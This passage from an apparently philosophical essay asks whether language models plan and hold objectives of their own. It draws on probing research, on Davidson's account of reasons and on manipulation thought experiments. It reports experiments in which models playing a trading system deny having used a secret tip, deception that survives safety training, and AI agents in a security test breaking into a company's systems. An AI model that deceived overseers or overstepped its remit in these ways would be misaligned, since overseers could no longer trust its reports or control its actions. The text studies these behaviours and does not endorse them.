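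### Maps and plans on a grid

A model that walks away from its goal might not be pursuing it, or might be wrong about where the goal is. To tell which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the internal state of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that kept picking up useless keys, and compared the model's moves with that map.

The probes labelled roughly 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. They were good at finding roughly where the model and the goal were, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but poor at finding walls. A simpler probe labelled only about 39% of squares correctly on grids where the better one reached 76%, so an observer with only the simpler probe might have concluded that the model had no map.

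On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. The inference is reasonable, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. On a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would be right by chance even on a poorly decoded grid.

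They also decoded upcoming moves. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell to about 60%. Longer plans were harder to decode, and the best probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route often repeats the same move several times.

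None of this establishes that the model used the map. Patching single layers at the tokens the researchers had tested had no effect. Patching changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues accept that it remains an open question whether the map affects the model's moves.

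The same method might help explain why the model fetched useless keys. The probes had labels for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position, but none for keys. If later probes showed that the model represented a key in the same way as the goal, and changing that representation stopped it from fetching keys, this would favour the explanation that it had a second goal over the one that it was following a pattern from descriptions of games.

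### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Networks that learned to play games show clearer evidence of planning. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search through possible moves that the program normally adds. In some positions, the network represented the move it would make on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. A probe could predict this later move with 92% accuracy in positions with one clearly best line of play. Interfering with the network's activity on the square where the later move would end had an unusually large effect on the move it selected now, so the network was using this information as well as representing it.

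Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They found that parts of its internal state represented which way it would push a box from each square, and they called these parts path channels. Other parts of the network extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path ran into an obstacle, the network could weaken that path and let another replace it. This looks much like the route planner's search, although nobody programmed it.

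Jacopin points out that the Sokoban network learned a task that requires planning, while a language model mostly learns to predict the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that this might matter because a model in this kind of training never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", it still receives the correct word, "an", before it has to predict the next one. A Sokoban player, by contrast, can't undo pushing a box into a corner. If this is right, language models that have also learned from the results of whole answers may plan more than the small models in these studies do.

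### What inner evidence adds

The experiments on Claude can show when it selected "rabbit", which the couplet alone can't, and they provide much of the evidence we would need to call the selection a choice. The model represented at least two possible endings, and the activity representing one of them shaped the line that led to it. Evidence from inside a model can also show that its own account is wrong. Claude said it had added two numbers by the method taught in school, but its internal activity showed that it hadn't.

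There is less evidence that Claude evaluated the endings. The trace shows why "rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates, since both rhyme with "grab it", but it is less clear why Claude used "rabbit", though the mention of a carrot presumably helped. Researchers could test this by changing the first line to one about a monk, which would suit "habit" better, and measuring how strongly each candidate was active. If the candidates' relative activity depended on how well each word suited the line, and changing that activity changed the ending, it would have the same role as expected minutes in the route planner.

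The September study didn't find planning at the line break in the small models, which suggests that they select a rhyme later. But a late selection can also be a choice, so this result doesn't show whether the models choose the rhyme. They may have compared several words just before it, which the search wasn't designed to detect.

Inner evidence alone can't show that a system has a stake in the result. Suppose researchers found a feature for amused readers that strengthened "rabbit". This would show that the model represented an effect on its readers and that this influenced its choice of word, but not that it would mind if nobody laughed. Researchers name features after the text that activates them, so a feature called "disappointment" may be active whenever a passage is about anybody's disappointment. Finding it active after a bad rhyme wouldn't show whether the model was disappointed.

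## Whether the objective belongs to the system

Suppose an editor asks a poet and a language model for a couplet that will make children laugh. Both may choose "rabbit" because it suits that aim, but the aim came from the editor. A system can make a choice in pursuit of someone else's aim, as the route planner did. It is less clear that a system has agency of its own if it only pursues objectives that other people supply.

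### Having a reason and acting for it

A reason can fit an action perfectly without being why the person did it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued this in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards some kind of action, and a belief that the action performed is of that kind.

The poet may have written "rabbit" only because she found it funny, even if she also had a reason to write it in knowing that it would please her editor. Davidson holds that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to write it. Some philosophers thought instead that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn. Davidson objects that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, which may not be why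 he raised it.

Even when a reason causes the action it supports, it may do so in the wrong way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes a later example of Davidson's. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go on purpose.

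Something similar could happen in a language model. The word "children" in the editor's request might make "rabbit" more likely only because children's stories are full of rabbits. The request would then lead the model to a suitable word without any part of the model comparing that word with the editor's aim.

An experimenter can look for the real reason by removing the others. If the poet hears that her editor has left and still writes "rabbit", she didn't need the aim of pleasing him. (It might still have played a part before, if either reason would have been enough.)

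### The identification problem

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* raises a harder problem. Its author, Yakov Shkolnikov, defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and he compares this with Davidson's idea that the real reason must causally explain the action. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Its training and the text in front of it determine a model's response, apart from the random draw, which affects the words but supplies no objective.
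2. The training, the text or the program around the model can supply an objective.
3. An objective from one of these sources is enough to explain the behaviour.
4. So the behaviour could be the same whether or not the model also had an objective of its own.
5. So the behaviour isn't evidence that it has one.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit both explanations equally well.

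Shkolnikov reached this conclusion after experiments in which two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system called Alpha that had traded on a secret tip. He measured how strongly each model preferred to deny having the tip. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when Alpha's manager didn't know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect varied a lot in size with the wording of the question, but denial evidently depended in part on whether it could mislead somebody.

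It was harder to say whose objective the denial served. When denial protected Alpha's profits, telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns raised its preference for denial by 12 points on positively worded questions. If Gemma had been pursuing returns, the same instruction should have lowered that preference when denial forfeited the profits, but the preference still rose by 3 points. Perhaps the instruction suggested a type of character, and Gemma continued the story as such characters usually behave. The evidence is tentative because the models hadn't reliably understood which answer would cost money.

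Shkolnikov first gave the models only the objective and the circumstances. When he also told them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, the preference for denial was 48 points higher for Gemma and 24 points higher for Qwen, so the models did not simply work out a deceptive tactic from the objective.

Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that establishes a model's own agency from deceptive behaviour, and he doesn't design one. He says it would count against a model's agency if the model stopped working on a task when engineers removed the program that keeps calling it, or if its objective changed with the prompt, because either would show that the objective came from outside. He applies this to an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The agents were persistent and adaptable, but their objective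 came from the prompt, and the surrounding program kept them working on it.

Persistence without such a program wouldn't be enough for him either, because a language model keeps producing text until it produces a token that ends the response, whether or not it wants anything. He seems to be looking for an objective that stays inside the model when prompts and test conditions change, with causal evidence that it organises what the model does. He suggests that a system might have to learn from the physical world to acquire such an objective, because its engineers would then not have constructed everything that shaped it.

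The argument is convincing about prompts. If a model drops an objective as soon as the prompt changes, we need not suppose the objective was ever its own. But the argument excludes too much when applied to training. Whatever persists in a model's weights got there through training, so by the third step no lasting objective could count as the model's own, and the evidence Shkolnikov asks for could never be enough. Learning from the physical world wouldn't obviously help, because a robot that learned in a real warehouse would still have learned from rewards that engineers chose. Shkolnikov also accepts that bacteria and Venus flytraps have objectives, even though natural selection supplied them.

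A system's objective can explain its behaviour even if the objective came from somewhere else. If the poet likes comic rhymes because her grandmother used to recite them, the grandmother helps to explain the couplet, but only because the poet still has that taste. Training could explain a model's behaviour in the same way, by leaving an objective in its weights that now guides what it does. It could also leave a collection of habits with no objective behind them. Experiments might be able to distinguish these two cases, even though both result from training.

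### Upbringing, commissions and genre

People often adopt objectives from others. A poet can aim to rhyme even though someone else invented the couplet. A commission looks more like a prompt, since a poet hired by an editor to write a funny children's poem may not care whether children laugh. But her own objectives determine which borrowed ones she takes on. She took the job because she wanted the money or liked the idea, and she could have turned it down. If the editor asked her to mock a friend, she might refuse.

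A language model would show something similar if it accepted some requests and refused others by a standard that wasn't in the requests. A model that took on any objective it was given would be more like the person in one of Shkolnikov's examples who reads out a misleading script on instruction but isn't the source of its plan to deceive.

Many models do nothing until somebody prompts them, but this probably matters less. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. He adds that a drone assigned to guard a coastline for months would have to take initiatives of its own, even though its task came from somebody else.

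### Manipulated people

Stories about manipulation press the worry that no objective is anyone's own. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, discuss four cases devised by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In each, a Professor Plum reasons selfishly and kills a person called White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly just before he decides.
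2. Manipulators programmed him in advance to reason that way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that instilled the same tendencies.
4. He acquired them in an ordinary deterministic world without any manipulators.

Many people judge that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true. His argument is about responsibility, which requires more than having an objective of one's own, but it is just as hard to say at which case the selfish aims become Plum's. Training a language model resembles the second case, and bringing up a child resembles the third.

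Michael McKenna replies that the argument also works in reverse. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case, and if neighbouring cases don't differ, there is no decisive reason to deny it in the first case either.

Harry Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on where their desires came from. On his view, a person's will is free when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. An addict who hates his craving and gives in to it lacks this freedom, because he wants to act on a different desire.

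Alfred Mele's story of Sally shows why this view can be hard to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, and the desire surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Sally endorses her desire about as fully as Frankfurt could require, yet many people would say that it isn't really hers. Chuck, by contrast, had deliberately worked on himself until he enjoyed cruelty wholeheartedly.

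Training could give a language model both an objective and the endorsement of it. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* describes an exchange about a document setting out the values Claude's training aimed to instil. Claude wrote that it couldn't tell whether its endorsement of those values was just another product of training. The person replied that nothing can control its own origin, and that someone can be autonomous if their values are coherent, they endorse those values on reflection, and the values shape their behaviour in the way they want. Claude agreed at once. The person's argument is philosophically reasonable, but Claude's agreement is weak evidence that Claude meets these conditions, because models easily give way to the people they talk to.

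Other philosophers think that a desire is an agent's own only if it has the right history. On "bypassing" views, Sally differs from Chuck because he used his ability to control his own mental life in acquiring his values, while her new values bypassed hers. On "manipulator-focused" views, what matters is that somebody manipulated her. To test the manipulator-focused view, a variant of the story has a freak electromagnetic storm make the same changes in a woman called Natalie. If Sally's desire isn't her own, it is hard to see why Natalie's would be. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concludes that cases like Natalie's give supporters of bypassing views no reason to adopt manipulator-focused ones. Such cases also suggest that an objective that training produced by accident is no more a model's own than one its engineers intended.

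Bypassing views are harder to apply when there is not yet any capacity to evaluate values that could be bypassed. Mele imagines a goddess who creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie's abilities develop normally, and nobody interferes with them. The first stage of a language model's training is similar, because an untrained network can't evaluate anything. Later training alters a system that can already compare and criticise values, so it is closer to what happened to Sally, if the model had any values by then.

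Interference during the act is easier to judge. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a direct manipulator's activity becomes part of the process that causes the act, so the act isn't an exercise of the victim's intentional agency. Anthropic's researchers did something much like this when they injected "green" into Claude's activity at the line break, and the resulting ending served their purpose. Training, by contrast, is normally over before the model starts the couplet.

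List doesn't think free will requires control over everything that shaped one's personality and preferences, because then nobody could have it. A judge asks whether the defendant was a competent adult or was sleepwalking, not whether he controlled how his character formed. It seems right to treat objectives the same way. No poet controlled everything that shaped his objectives, so requiring such control wouldn't distinguish a poet from a model, and it is more useful to ask what guides each of them now.

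### Measuring causes from within

One way to make "from within" precise is to calculate how much of an action's cause lies inside the agent. Larissa Albantakis and her co-authors tried this in *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019), using simulated agents called animats. Each animat had one or two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden nodes, and every node was either on or off. It moved left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The researchers let 50 populations evolve for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

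| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

For each movement, they worked out which states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier had caused it, and how strongly. They divided each cause's strength equally among its nodes. In one example, a motor was off because one sensor and one hidden node had both been on. This cause had a strength of 1.415 bits, and the hidden node's half counted as internal. They then looked for the causes of those causes, up to 15 steps back or until only sensors were left.

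Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causation in animats with one sensor than in the baseline group. The hard task didn't increase that share, but the chains of causes were longer both with one sensor and with the hard task. Animats that see less, or have more blocks to tell apart, need more memory, which would explain the longer chains. Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations learned to succeed in at least 80% of trials, and the main comparisons use only those.

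The measure locates an action's causes but does not identify whose objective the action serves. The researchers' selection rule gave every animat its task, however much of the causation was internal. Nearly all the causation in a software random-number generator would also be internal, yet the generator has no objective. Sally's implanted values would also count as internal.

The calculation also counts only the changing states of the nodes as causes. The evolved rule about which blocks to catch is stored in how the nodes affect one another, much as what a language model has learned is stored in its weights. An objective stored there could shape every movement without being counted as a cause.

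### Evidence of an objective of one's own

Suppose a model seems to have an objective nobody has mentioned to it, such as not humiliating people. If it keeps to this objective when a user asks for a cruel joke, assigns it the role of a spiteful comedian, or says nothing about cruelty, that would be evidence that the objective didn't come from the prompt. Training could produce such an objective by rewarding gentle replies to thousands of different prompts. Training can make other behaviour persist too. Shkolnikov cites experiments in which researchers trained models to deceive and the deception survived later safety training.

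Transfer to unfamiliar settings is more informative. When planning a dinner, a model that has the objective of avoiding humiliation is more likely to seat a nervous guest away from a bully than a model that has only learned to write gentle jokes. Shkolnikov warns that behaviour can be new to a task and still recombine patterns from training. This is a good objection when the new setting resembles the old ones, but when the settings have little in common except that somebody might be humiliated, an objective is a simpler explanation than a separate habit for each.

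The model might also give up something else for the objective, but this is weak evidence that the objective is its own unless it was already pursuing what it gave up. In one of his trading experiments, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's profits were fictional and that he was scoring their own performance separately. When he made the two objectives conflict, the models' preferences moved towards the score by about 5 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. But both objectives had some influence, he couldn't make the stakes comparable, and he had supplied both objectives himself. A better test would use something the model already pursues without instruction, such as finishing the task. Even then, the model might be imitating the many stories in which good people make sacrifices, so the experimenter should vary how much it has to give up and see whether it stops making the sacrifice when the loss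 is large and the harm it would prevent is trivial.

Researchers could also look for a cause inside the model that they can alter. Suppose they found activity that represented the risk of humiliating someone, and weakening it made the model's jokes and seating plans crueller without changing its skill at either. That would be good evidence that one objective influenced both kinds of behaviour. To show that the objective didn't just come from the prompt, the activity would also have to occur when the prompt didn't mention humiliation, because even an objective taken from the prompt must have some inner cause while the model is following it.

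Training could produce all of these results, and whether that matters depends on how it produced them. If engineers rewarded the model for passing these particular tests, the results show only that it learned to pass them. If training left a single objective that also guides the model in situations its engineers never considered, we have as much reason to call that objective the model's own as we have to call a child's kindness her own when she learned it from her parents. An outsider who doesn't know what the training included will find it hard to tell which happened. The child's parents have a similar difficulty while she lives at home, and they learn more once she has moved out and has to decide how to treat strangers.
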